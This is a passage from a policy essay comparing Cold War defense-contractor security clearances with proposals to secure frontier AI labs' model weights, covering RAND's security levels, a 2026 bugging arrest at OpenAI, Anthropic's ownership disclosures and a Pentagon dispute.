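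Hogan (1998), in *A Cross of Iron*, covers many of the same years and is less favorable. He found that both sides in the debates of the time feared a slide into a garrison state and understood that they were building the country's first peacetime national security state. A passage from the book, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' review of Friedberg, lists its drawbacks for Americans: less federal money for housing and education, military influence in civilian affairs, an "increasingly imperial presidency", higher taxes and persistent deficits. But Hogan also thought the outcome could have been much worse.

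Friedberg and Hogan disagree less about what happened than about what to compare it with. By Marcus's figures, defense took 1.2 percent of national product in 1939, 38 percent at the wartime peak, and between 9 and 10 percent a year from 1955. The share from 1955 was about a quarter of the wartime peak, which fits Friedberg's argument, and about eight times the 1939 share, which fits Hogan's.

Neither comparison fully answers Hayes. Friedberg says that the Cold War's effects on American politics, law and culture are not his main concern. His evidence is about how much money, labor and industry the state took, and hardly about whom it vetted or silenced. William Greene lost his clearance and his career in 1953, during the period Friedberg admires for its restraint. A state can keep taxes moderate and buy its missiles from private firms while treating engineers unjustly. The case for bounded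 secrecy therefore has to come from the clearance system's own history, though Friedberg explains why the pressure for a stronger state didn't simply win.

### Private in name only

Friedberg's account and the counterargument both assume that the contractors were private. The political scientist H. L. Nieburg disputed that assumption in *In the Name of Science* (1966). He described a "contract state" in which the government gives public work to nominally private companies and carries much of the cost and risk, while the companies keep the profits and avoid the scrutiny a government office would face.

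The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called the big defense firms public and demanded their nationalization in the title of a 1969 *New York Times* article, as the History News Network's *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry* reports. Under his plan, described in Time's *Aerospace*, the government would buy out a company's shareholders with US bonds once the company depended on government business to a certain degree. *Time* saw some logic in this, since a public owner could keep skilled teams together when orders were slack, but thought few Americans would like it.

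Good evidence supported the diagnosis. Marcus reports that Republic Aviation, McDonnell and Grumman sold less than 10 percent of their output to anyone but the government and its prime contractors. In 1961 the aircraft industry had the lowest profit on sales of 21 manufacturing industries, at 2.2 percent, but the third-highest return on invested capital, at 11.6 percent. One would expect this pattern if the government had supplied part of the factories, and a consulting firm that studied the industry concluded that such help had greatly raised profits.

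Government money brought government control over contractors. Marcus compares the defense contract to a constitution because it set minimum wages, banned discrimination in hiring, favored American materials and let the government inspect the company's books. Officials could also have a say in whether the company made a part or bought it. In 1963 a court held a construction company to a termination clause that was missing from its contract, because the regulations required the clause. Many retired officers also work for contractors, and Hanson raises this overlap as a fair objection to Friedberg's neat distinction between public and private.

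One test of these companies' independence is whether they can do things a government arsenal cannot, such as survive on revenue from other customers, turn down work, or sue the government.

Contractors vary widely in how much they depend on the government as a customer. Grumman in the 1960s would have failed without government business, but Larkfield Sensors could lose its Navy contract and still sell to turbine makers. Urenco USA sells uranium enrichment to power companies. The Hoover Institution describes today's contractors as having the government for their "sole customer", which is true of a shipyard that builds only submarines but not of Boeing, which also sells airliners.

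Refusals are harder to find, partly because a company that turns down secret work can rarely talk about it. One became public in 2006, when *USA Today* reported that the telephone company Qwest had refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records because it doubted the request was legal. Qwest also did classified government work. Its former chief executive later alleged that the agency had punished the refusal by withholding a contract, but he was fighting an insider trading case, which gave him an obvious motive to say so. Other carriers cooperated with the agency. In the 1960s, the four companies developing gas centrifuges stopped when the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to.

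Contractors often take the government to court. Boeing went to the Tax Court when a federal board found its profits excessive, and the builders of the A-12 litigated against the Navy for more than two decades. These suits are signs of independence, since a government-owned arsenal can't sue its own department. But the companies were fighting over money. When Greene lost his clearance, his employer dismissed him, and he had to sue on his own.

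Most contractors are therefore independent as businesses but much less independent as a check on the government. This matters less to the nuclear-state thesis than it may seem, because Hayes and Ayres predicted what would happen to society, not who would employ the guards. Even if Grumman was in effect a government department, it kept dangerous secrets and the country remained a democracy. Dependence on the government does weaken the narrower claim that *private* firms can be trusted with such secrets. It also matters when outsiders rely on a company to refuse government requests, as telephone customers did after September 11.

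Dependence can also work in the other direction. Sapolsky and colleagues argue that after the Cold War contractors and members of Congress protected each other, so that by 1999 private firms employed 400,000 more defense workers than in 1976. At most one production line for military aircraft, ships or armored vehicles had closed since the Cold War ended. Soldiers rule Lasswell's garrison state, but here politicians buy weapons that the soldiers may not want, to save jobs at home. That is wasteful, but it is a fault of electoral politics and doesn't suggest that elections are about to end.

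### Secrets that do not kill by the thousand

A more damaging objection is that contractors mostly guard secrets whose theft would not lead to martial law in the way Ayres describes. That would require the theft of something that a small group could use within days and that a search might still recover.

Few contractor secrets fit that description. The noise levels of Larkfield's submarine pumps are useful only to a state with a navy. Stolen codes or missile submarine positions could decide a war, but the thief would again be a state, so officials would have little reason to search American homes.

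A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a society that guards catastrophic things has a 10 percent chance of remaining democratic for fifty years if the thesis is true, and a 90 percent chance if it is false. Someone who gave the thesis a 50 percent probability, and then saw such a society remain democratic for that long, should lower the probability to 10 percent. Now suppose there is only a 20 percent chance that contractor secrets are of the catastrophic kind. If they are not, democracy has a 90 percent chance of surviving whether or not the thesis is true. The overall chance of survival under the thesis is then 74 percent (20 percent of 10 plus 80 percent of 90), and fifty years of the contractor record should lower the same observer's probability only from 50 to about 45 percent.

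Defenders of the counterargument can point to harder cases. Private companies have long run the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles American nuclear warheads and stores thousands of plutonium cores. The two naval fuel plants hold uranium that thieves could turn into a bomb. These are the materials Ayres had in mind, and workers at such sites are under heavy guard while people in the surrounding towns vote and protest as before.

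But these cases are weak where Larkfield is strong. The government owns Pantex and the warheads in it, and it is the main buyer of the fuel plants' uranium, so Nieburg and Galbraith would hardly have called the operators private. The clearly independent companies tend to hold secrets whose loss would not be catastrophic for a country. Urenco comes closest to combining independence from Washington with a world-changing secret, but European governments own much of it, and its Dutch operation failed to keep centrifuge designs from Abdul Qadeer Khan. None of these companies is a clear example of a private firm with customers besides the government that has kept a secret for decades when a leak would have been catastrophic.

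The hard cases count against a sweeping version of the thesis, that any amount of plutonium corrupts the society that guards it. They are weaker evidence about Ayres's own forecast, which concerned a commercial plutonium industry.

### Companies that never applied

Cleared contractors also chose this work. A company that dislikes the rules can stay out or withdraw, and employees can look for other jobs, though this is hard for an engineer whose profession depends on defense. Those who remain have usually decided the work is worth the burden, so their good behavior is weak evidence of how companies would behave under rules they could not opt out of.

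Companies compete so hard for this work that they will put up with a good deal to keep it. According to one of the studies Marcus summarizes, 18 percent of the aerospace industry's best scientists and engineers were writing proposals in the early 1960s, and three quarters of the proposals failed.

Enforcement depends on companies wanting clearances. Contractors report most of the security violations that DCSA records, and the worst DCSA can normally do to a company is take away its clearance. A company that never wanted a clearance would have little reason to report its own mistakes and might be relieved to lose it. The government would need fines or prosecutions instead, and many more inspectors than DCSA has now. Applying the same rules to unwilling companies would therefore push the system toward more surveillance.

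This does not make a universal rule authoritarian. Democracies routinely bind unwilling people through taxes and safety laws, and the Cold War draft went much further than any security rule by sending men to fight. In the period Friedberg studies, the government conscripted soldiers but generally bargained with arms makers. It limited compulsion, using less of it through the 1950s and ending the draft in 1973.

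The American secrecy law closest to a universal rule is the one on Restricted Data, which binds even people who have never signed a secrecy agreement. It has not silenced American physicists, partly because officials have seldom enforced it against outsiders. Its record supports the claim that a democracy can have such a rule. But the contractor record doesn't show whether a democracy could enforce one widely against people who resist, because contractors agreed to their restrictions.

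### Necessity, pressure and the day after a theft

In Winner's strong version, a technology requires certain political conditions to work. If the thesis is that guarding any very dangerous secret requires an authoritarian society, the American record contradicts it. The United States lost some secrets, but it kept enough of the dangerous ones to avoid catastrophe, with courts and elections in place. One real exception is enough to refute a claim of necessity, even if the system was often unjust and most contractors held lesser secrets. If the strong version covers only a large commercial plutonium industry, the record does not contradict it, because the United States never built one.

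The Cold War also offers a reason to distrust claims that a technology forces a country toward a stronger or a weaker government. Friedberg discusses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's suggestion, almost the reverse of Hayes's, that nuclear weapons were so destructive that the United States could defend itself with a weak government. Friedberg answers that other responses to the bomb had powerful supporters and would have needed a much stronger state, and that the Soviet Union responded to the same weapons very differently. The Soviet comparison is limited because the country was a dictatorship before it had the bomb. It can show that the weapon did not make the two societies alike, but not that it had no effect on either.

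Winner's weak version, that dangerous technology is strongly compatible with authoritarian politics and keeps generating arguments for it, fits the record better. Officials have repeatedly tried to extend controls beyond the secrets that justified them. The 1950 law against Communists covered harmless jobs in defense plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hid a uranium leak from the town of Erwin, and the Defense Department now proposes to apply foreign ownership rules to unclassified contracts. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* notes that during the debates over the two world wars, opponents of American intervention warned that fighting abroad would militarize the country, and supporters replied that staying out would do so. Even the fear of a garrison state could therefore be used to argue for more military effort.

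But the pressure did not always succeed. The Supreme Court struck down the 1950 law as applied to Eugene Robel, and the commission released many of the Erwin documents after Congress protested. Friedberg's work helps explain such reversals, because courts and a legislature that share power with the executive can act against it. The weak version correctly describes one force among several. It gives no reason to expect that force to prevail, but it does give a reason to watch what happens when the opposing institutions weaken.

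The contractor record is least relevant to Ayres's prediction about emergencies. No contractor is known to have suffered the kind of theft that he expected to lead to curfews and house searches. Decades without such a theft are good news about security, but they can't refute a claim about what would happen after one.

Americans have experienced attacks, and the government's responses to them give Ayres some support. The National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance after September 11 reached people who had no connection to secret work. In April 2013, after two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, the governor of Massachusetts asked about a million people to stay indoors while police hunted one fugitive. Officers searched house to house in part of Watertown without warrants, and most residents cooperated. The governor lifted the request that evening, before police had caught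 the man, because a city could not stay shut indefinitely. He might have kept it in place if the fugitive had been carrying enough plutonium for a bomb.

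## What it would take to clear an AI lab

Cleared contractors asked for their clearances, and most of them hold secrets that a country could survive losing. A frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, may differ on both points. Its most valuable secret is its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to develop it. Several writers have proposed guarding labs as strictly as weapons programs. One way to judge the idea is to consider how each NISP rule would affect a lab.

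### A recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Security footage showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, not with espionage.

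A court filing also describes contacts with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought plane tickets to Saudi Arabia for Alfozan's wife and infant son. These are still allegations, but in January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China.

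Five people told reporters that OpenAI staff had been warning management about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Most of the company's code was in one shared repository, so an engineer with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, which defense contractors' need-to-know rule is meant to prevent. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. The company evidently thought there was a lot to fix, because in August, before anyone found the recorder, it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to AsiaOne.

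Alfozan allegedly also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. This is a new version of the problem Edward Snowden exposed, because an AI assistant that can search everything may give every employee allowed to use it as much access as a system administrator.

The labs have begun to build their own defenses, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. It told investors that people with false identities keep applying for jobs, and that foreign states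 may pressure staff after they join.

These measures resemble a private version of the National Industrial Security Program, with closed areas, vetting and an insider threat program. But the labs lack the government's access to criminal and intelligence records, and no agency visits them to check that their security works.

### Five levels of security

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, listed 38 ways to attack a lab and defined five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop:

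- Level 1: an amateur with a few days and about $1,000.
- Level 2: a professional who looks for easy targets and can spend weeks and about $10,000.
- Level 3: a cybercrime group, or an insider, with months and up to $1 million.
- Level 4: a routine operation by a leading state's hackers, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million.
- Level 5: a top-priority operation by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

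The NISPOM rule, by contrast, prescribes particular safeguards, and nobody certifies that the company could stop a particular attacker. Christopher Boyce and Harold Martin were insiders, which made them Level 3 threats, and their cleared employers did not stop them. A facility clearance therefore does not guarantee even Level 3 security.

Public estimates of AI labs' security come mostly from the labs' own promises. In the 2025 policy essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for comparable models. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard meant to stop criminal groups but not the most sophisticated state attackers, so it was aiming for about Level 3. Nevo thought that no existing facility could both make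 full use of a frontier model and protect it from a determined state, and that the United States was years away from having one.

Those estimates are more than a year old, and the labs have tightened security since. The OpenAI case suggests that at least one of them still had trouble with insiders in the autumn of 2026. But OpenAI found the recorder within about two days, while Boyce took cipher keys out of TRW for nearly two years without the company noticing.

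### From lockdown to self-regulation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government-grade secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that China could easily steal the labs' model weights and their ideas for better algorithms, and that no private company could prevent this without the government's help. He wanted researchers to hold clearances and work in rooms built for secret intelligence, with data centers cut off from outside networks. He also accepted that staff would be constantly monitored and much less free to leave. These conditions would fail the test of consent and exit, which even the makers of submarine parts pass today.

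Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, took a similar view in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The firm interviewed lab employees and former intelligence and special forces personnel, and concluded that data centers, their foreign-made parts and the labs' own staff were vulnerable to Chinese operations. It argued that a government-backed project to build superhuman AI would have to solve these problems first.

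Nevo's program is more cautious. The government would spend two to three years developing the means to reach Level 5, and could decide later whether anyone had to use them. It would start with a small data center that runs models but does not train them, then build full-size ones for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites, and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's laboratories. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with their best methods, including stolen or borrowed employee credentials. By comparison, the two fuel plants that hold bomb-grade uranium face a mock attack once every three years.

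Nevo proposes that the federal cybersecurity agency and DCSA design a screening process for staff with access to sensitive systems. The essay does not call for a citizenship rule. Under a risk-based approach like this, a Canadian who can copy the weights would face a much more thorough check than a Chinese citizen who designs the website. A researcher whose parents live under a government that might threaten them could get closer attention and more help.

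Labs cannot easily set up such a scheme alone. Federal law bars employers from rejecting applicants because of their national origin and, in most cases, from preferring citizens over recent green card holders. It makes exceptions where another law or a government contract requires otherwise. Contractors can rely on those exceptions, but a lab whose only reason is concern about spies usually can't. Nevo therefore suggests that the screening may require changes to employment law.

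Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to get labs to adopt better security.

| Approach | Whom it binds | Strongest sanction | Security, in RAND's judgment | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Suspension of operations | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers who want federal business | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium |
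| Industry certification | Developers who join | Loss of certification | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Light |

The NISP most resembles authorization for federal use. It relies on a company's wish for government business, so a lab that earns its money from the public could stay out. Only the enforced standards would cover such a lab, and they would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. The researchers based their ratings on reasoned judgment, not measurement. They also assumed that a strict regime would have enough competent inspectors, which DCSA's backlog gives reason to doubt.

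None of the four approaches requires the government to classify anything. Under self-regulation, for example, the government could still let labs use its penetration testers and personnel vetting programs. Aschenbrenner's proposal does require classification, because a personnel clearance is permission to see classified information and has no use if there is none.

### What the government could classify

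Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the conditions for ordinary classification. An authorized official must decide to classify the information and be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must concern one of several listed subjects, including scientific and technological matters related to national security. A powerful model could easily meet these conditions. But the information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it, which excludes most of what labs make.

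Suppose a lab uses its own money to train a model on public text. The lab owns the weights, and no agency commissioned them. The order defines control as the power of the agency that *originated* the information to regulate access to it. Officials might claim control because export law restricts where the lab may send the weights, but that fits the definition poorly because a company originated them.

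If the Navy pays the lab to train the same model further on secret sonar recordings, however, it can classify the new weights, because they are a product made for the government and someone might be able to extract the recordings' contents from them. The government can also classify its own test results. If the National Security Agency discovers that a commercial model can break into a certain kind of military network, it can classify that finding while the model stays on sale. A model's account of how to build a hydrogen bomb could be Restricted Data, which is secret no matter who produces it.

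To classify a lab's ordinary weights, the government would have to gain ownership or control of them, or change the law. It could buy them, seize them and pay the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires, or offer the lab a contract that gives an agency real control over access. A 1951 law lets officials impose secrecy on private patent applications, but labs can avoid it by keeping their methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. Congress could also write an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI.

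A president could try to remove the ownership condition with a new executive order. The labs would probably sue, and the government would have to defend imposing secrecy on private work whose owner had never agreed to it. The 1979 *Progressive* case left open whether the government can do this.

The ownership condition also protects people outside the labs. Without it, an official could classify a graduate student's work on a cheaper way to train models, and she might not find out until she had posted her results. The present order bars officials from using classification to restrain competition and from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security. But that connection is much easier to argue for AI than for most sciences, because the same methods improve both tutoring software and cyberweapons.

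### Who would qualify

A lab's leadership would be the easier part to clear. The lab would need cleared citizens in the same three security posts as Larkfield, and its board could exclude other directors from classified information. Constantin notes that OpenAI's board already includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency.

The citizenship rule would hit the researchers much harder. MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States, and the rest elsewhere. A first degree is a rough guide to citizenship, since many immigrants naturalize. But if a lab had 1,000 researchers with the same backgrounds, and a third of the 630 who studied abroad had since become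 citizens, the other 420 still could not get a clearance.

The limited access authorization would not help most foreign researchers, because it covers only what the government may release to the person's home country. A Chinese researcher would therefore get access to practically nothing, even after ten years at the lab. Citizens could have difficulties too. Marijuana is legal in California but not under federal law, and admitting to its use on the questionnaire may lead to further questions. Full Top Secret cases took 243 days on average in 2025, which is a long time in a field where a model can be out of date within a year.

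Defenders of the rule can point to Alfozan, whom it would have excluded. The history of the atomic bomb supports the rule less strongly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, gave the Soviet Union detailed designs from Los Alamos, but so did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. Many of the project's best physicists were immigrants, and the United States would have built the bomb more slowly without them.

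Excluding researchers can also send their knowledge abroad. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of Communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. A lab that dismissed its Chinese researchers would give people who know its methods a strong reason to work for a competitor, and it would have difficulty enforcing a secrecy agreement in China.

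### Anthropic's owners on the SF 328

The rules on foreign ownership are easier to apply because Anthropic disclosed its structure before its shares began trading in November 2026. Its funding round that May included the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix, according to GIC (2026). Amazon and Google are larger owners, with projected stakes of 14.7 and 13.7 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026), but both are American.

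Holdings from one country count together, so small stakes can reach the SF 328's 5 percent threshold. For example, if GIC held 3 percent of Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares and Temasek held 2.5 percent, Anthropic would have to disclose them. DCSA would also weigh the fact that both investors belong to the same foreign government.

Their power over the company is small, though. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. A foreign investor with a few percent and no right to a board seat would usually require only a board resolution, which would not limit the secrets Anthropic could receive.

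The more awkward questions concern founders, trustees and employees, whom nobody would normally call foreign investors. If a founder or trustee were not a US citizen, a foreign person would share the power to choose directors, and DCSA would have to decide how much that mattered. Employees get their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. At a lab that recruits worldwide, foreign employees could easily hold 5 percent of Class E, and the company's own engineers would then count as a foreign interest on the form.

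A lab would also have to report on the form what share of its revenue comes from foreign sources, which is likely to be large if it sells subscriptions worldwide. Anthropic might have trouble calculating this share because it doesn't bill the customers who buy through cloud companies' marketplaces. Those marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reports. None of this would disqualify Anthropic, because DCSA could accept that thousands of small customers have no power over it. But the company would have to report many ordinary business facts to show that they were harmless.

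SpaceX shows that such disclosures can be incomplete. About a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from federal agencies, and some of its government contracts require facility and personnel clearances, according to its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing. It bought the AI lab xAI in February 2026. That month, Senators Warren and Kim (2026) asked the Defense Secretary about reports of hidden Chinese investment in SpaceX. *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) later identified one investor with ties to Chinese military contractors, after the reporters' news organization went to court for the information.

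Journalists had to sue to learn who owned part of one of the Pentagon's most important contractors, which supports GAO's old complaint that the system depends too much on what companies report. A lab with many rounds of private investment, some through intermediaries, would be at least as hard to check, though owning a few shares does not let anyone read rocket designs or model weights.

### Selling a secret model

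A lab also has to earn money, and it can give classified information only to people with a clearance and a need-to-know. Urenco USA sells enriched uranium to power companies, which never see the secret centrifuges that produce it. A lab's customers don't see its weights either, because they send a question to a data center and get back an answer.

The comparison is limited because a model's answers reveal a good deal about the model, whereas enriched uranium reveals very little about the centrifuge that made it. A competitor can train its own model to imitate millions of these answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the government called the weights secret because of what the model can do, it would have to explain why it let any paying customer copy part of that ability.

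An AI lab would also face practical obstacles. A computer that holds classified files normally has no open connection to the internet. When data must move from a secret network to a public one, agencies pass it through a checkpoint that inspects everything on the way out. This works best for predictable data such as ship positions. A model's free conversations with millions of people are about the hardest case, because the checkpoint would have to recognize a secret in any wording and any language. The cloud companies that run the models would also need clearances, as subcontractors with classified material on site.

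A rule restricting who may use a model can be enough to end its public sale. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models in June 2026, the company took them offline, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials could avoid most of these problems by classifying less. They could classify only the versions trained on government data, or only the results of dangerous tests. If they had bought control of a new model, they could keep it secret for a fixed period and release it once competitors had caught up. The executive order already tells officials to set a date or event for declassification, and for AI that date might be months away rather than decades. The lab would lose sales in the meantime and would expect the government to pay for the loss.

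### An enclave or the whole company

Labs that do classified work already need some cleared people and rooms. Companies usually put these in a *cleared enclave*, a separate unit with its own staff, rooms and networks, while the rest of the company stays open. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that work with classified information.

In an enclave, cleared engineers bring a finished model onto an authorized network and adapt it to the agency's secret data. The adapted version stays on that network. The enclave is a larger version of Larkfield's locked room, and the rest of the company can keep hiring foreigners and selling to the public.

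But an enclave protects the government's secrets, not the lab's. The researchers who trained the model work outside it, and the original weights are kept outside it too. A spy who wanted the model would target the company's unclassified side, as the hackers who wanted the Navy's missile project targeted an unclassified network in 2018.

The table compares an enclave with two wider options for a hypothetical lab with 4,000 employees. Of these, 80 do classified work and 600 can access the weights or the training code. In each of the wider groups, 40 percent are not citizens.

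| | Enclave | Everyone with access to the weights | Whole company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who need clearances | 80 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Current staff shut out | None, if the lab picks citizens | 240 | 1,600 |
| What it protects | Government data and models adapted to it | Weights and training methods as well | Business plans and product code as well |
| Legal basis | An ordinary classified contract | Government ownership or control of the weights, or a new law | The same, for far more information |

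DCSA could handle the number of people, since it already has about 4 million under continuous vetting. It would have more trouble finding inspectors who understand a training cluster and keeping up with computer systems that engineers change every day. DCSA takes 64 days on average to authorize a classified system, and many of those systems are far simpler than an AI lab's.

Clearing the whole company would also impose secrecy rules on employees who joined when it was open. A product designer would have to list foreign relatives and report trips abroad, or leave. Researchers who left would have to keep what they had learned secret for life, in an industry where people often move between competitors. The consent of all these employees would be as weak as that of the plutonium workers at Cimarron.

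Vetting would have stopped Alfozan, who could not have held a cleared job. An enclave would not have stopped him, because the conference room was outside any classified area. But vetting would not stop an American who passed the checks and changed later, as Boyce did. Simple room rules, such as banning personal electronics and regularly searching for hidden devices, would work against both.

The case for the middle option is therefore the strongest, and a lab could adopt most of it without classifying anything. It could limit access to the weights to a few hundred people, vet those people according to the risk they pose, keep the machines behind guarded doors and let government teams try to break in. That would protect the weights without excluding people because of their nationality. The main thing the lab would lack is the criminal penalties for leaking classified information, though theft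 of trade secrets is already a federal crime.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 9, 2026, the day agents arrested Alfozan, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about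 safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have good reason to talk to an outside evaluator and still send something a policy forbids. Aschenbrenner, who favors far stricter secrecy, has said OpenAI fired him in 2024 for sharing a document with outside researchers. OpenAI has denied that it fired him for his internal complaints about security.

If the information in the dispute had been classified, METR would have needed a sponsor, a facility clearance and approved storage, and the employees who read it would have had to be cleared citizens. The rules would have been clearer, because a researcher could have checked the recipient's clearance and need-to-know before sending anything. But sending the message, which led to the loss of a job at OpenAI, could have led to prison if the evaluator had no clearance. Most people facing that risk would say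 less to outsiders, even about things they were free to discuss.

The three researchers would also have gained some protection, because employees of defense contractors can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger to the authorities. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, but it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. The three could also have defended their clearances at a hearing, though OpenAI could still have dismissed them.

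People who depend on the evaluators' published reports would lose the most. METR could still test a classified model, but it would need the government's permission to publish what it found. If a test showed that a model behaved dangerously, the agency that relied on the model could decide whether the public heard about it. Foreign evaluators would have even less access. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before their release, would need an agreement between the two governments to see a classified one.

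A lab could keep some independent testing by giving evaluators clearances and placing them inside the company. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, though without any clearance requirement. The NRC publishes how many of its mock-attack exercises went badly but not at which sites, and the evaluators could report their results the same way. Readers would then learn how often models fail safety tests, but a customer asking about a particular model would have to rely on the lab's own account.

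## Government control of AI labs without clearances

In 2026 the US government cut foreign nationals off from two AI models, shut one lab out of defense work and got three companies to stop a line of research. Officials used export law, procurement law, testing agreements and plain requests, none of which depended on a facility clearance. These tools differ widely in how much warning a company gets and whether anyone outside the government can overrule the decision.

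### The June export order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company took both models offline. The department withdrew the order on June 30.

Export law can apply inside the United States through the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. Showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to Canada. The rule ordinarily does not apply to permanent residents, although they cannot get a clearance under the NISP. In other respects export control goes further than the NISP, because it can cover technology that the government neither owns nor paid for, and it does not require the company's agreement.

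The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of a technology. The department usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also write to a single company and require a license from the day the letter arrives. It sent the chipmaker Nvidia such a letter in August 2022 to stop sales of advanced AI chips to China. A company can appeal some decisions within the department. But the 2018 law exempts export controls from the statute that normally lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions, so in court the company has to argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers.

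There is a good argument for a power this fast. If a foreign intelligence service uses a new model to break into a network, no later rule can undo the damage, and other attackers might learn what to try from a public explanation of the danger. A comment period of several months would be too slow for a model that goes on sale next week.

The June order also did harm that a slower process might have revealed. A company that sells to the public can't easily tell which customers are foreign, so the ban on foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the models. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access because of their nationality, without the individual assessment that a contractor employee gets before losing a clearance. The order lasted only 18 days, but the department that imposed it also decided when to lift it.

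### The Defense Department's case against Anthropic

Anthropic was already a cleared contractor when its dispute with the Defense Department began. DCSA had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

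That fall, the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both existed only as contract terms. The company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions.

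On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4.

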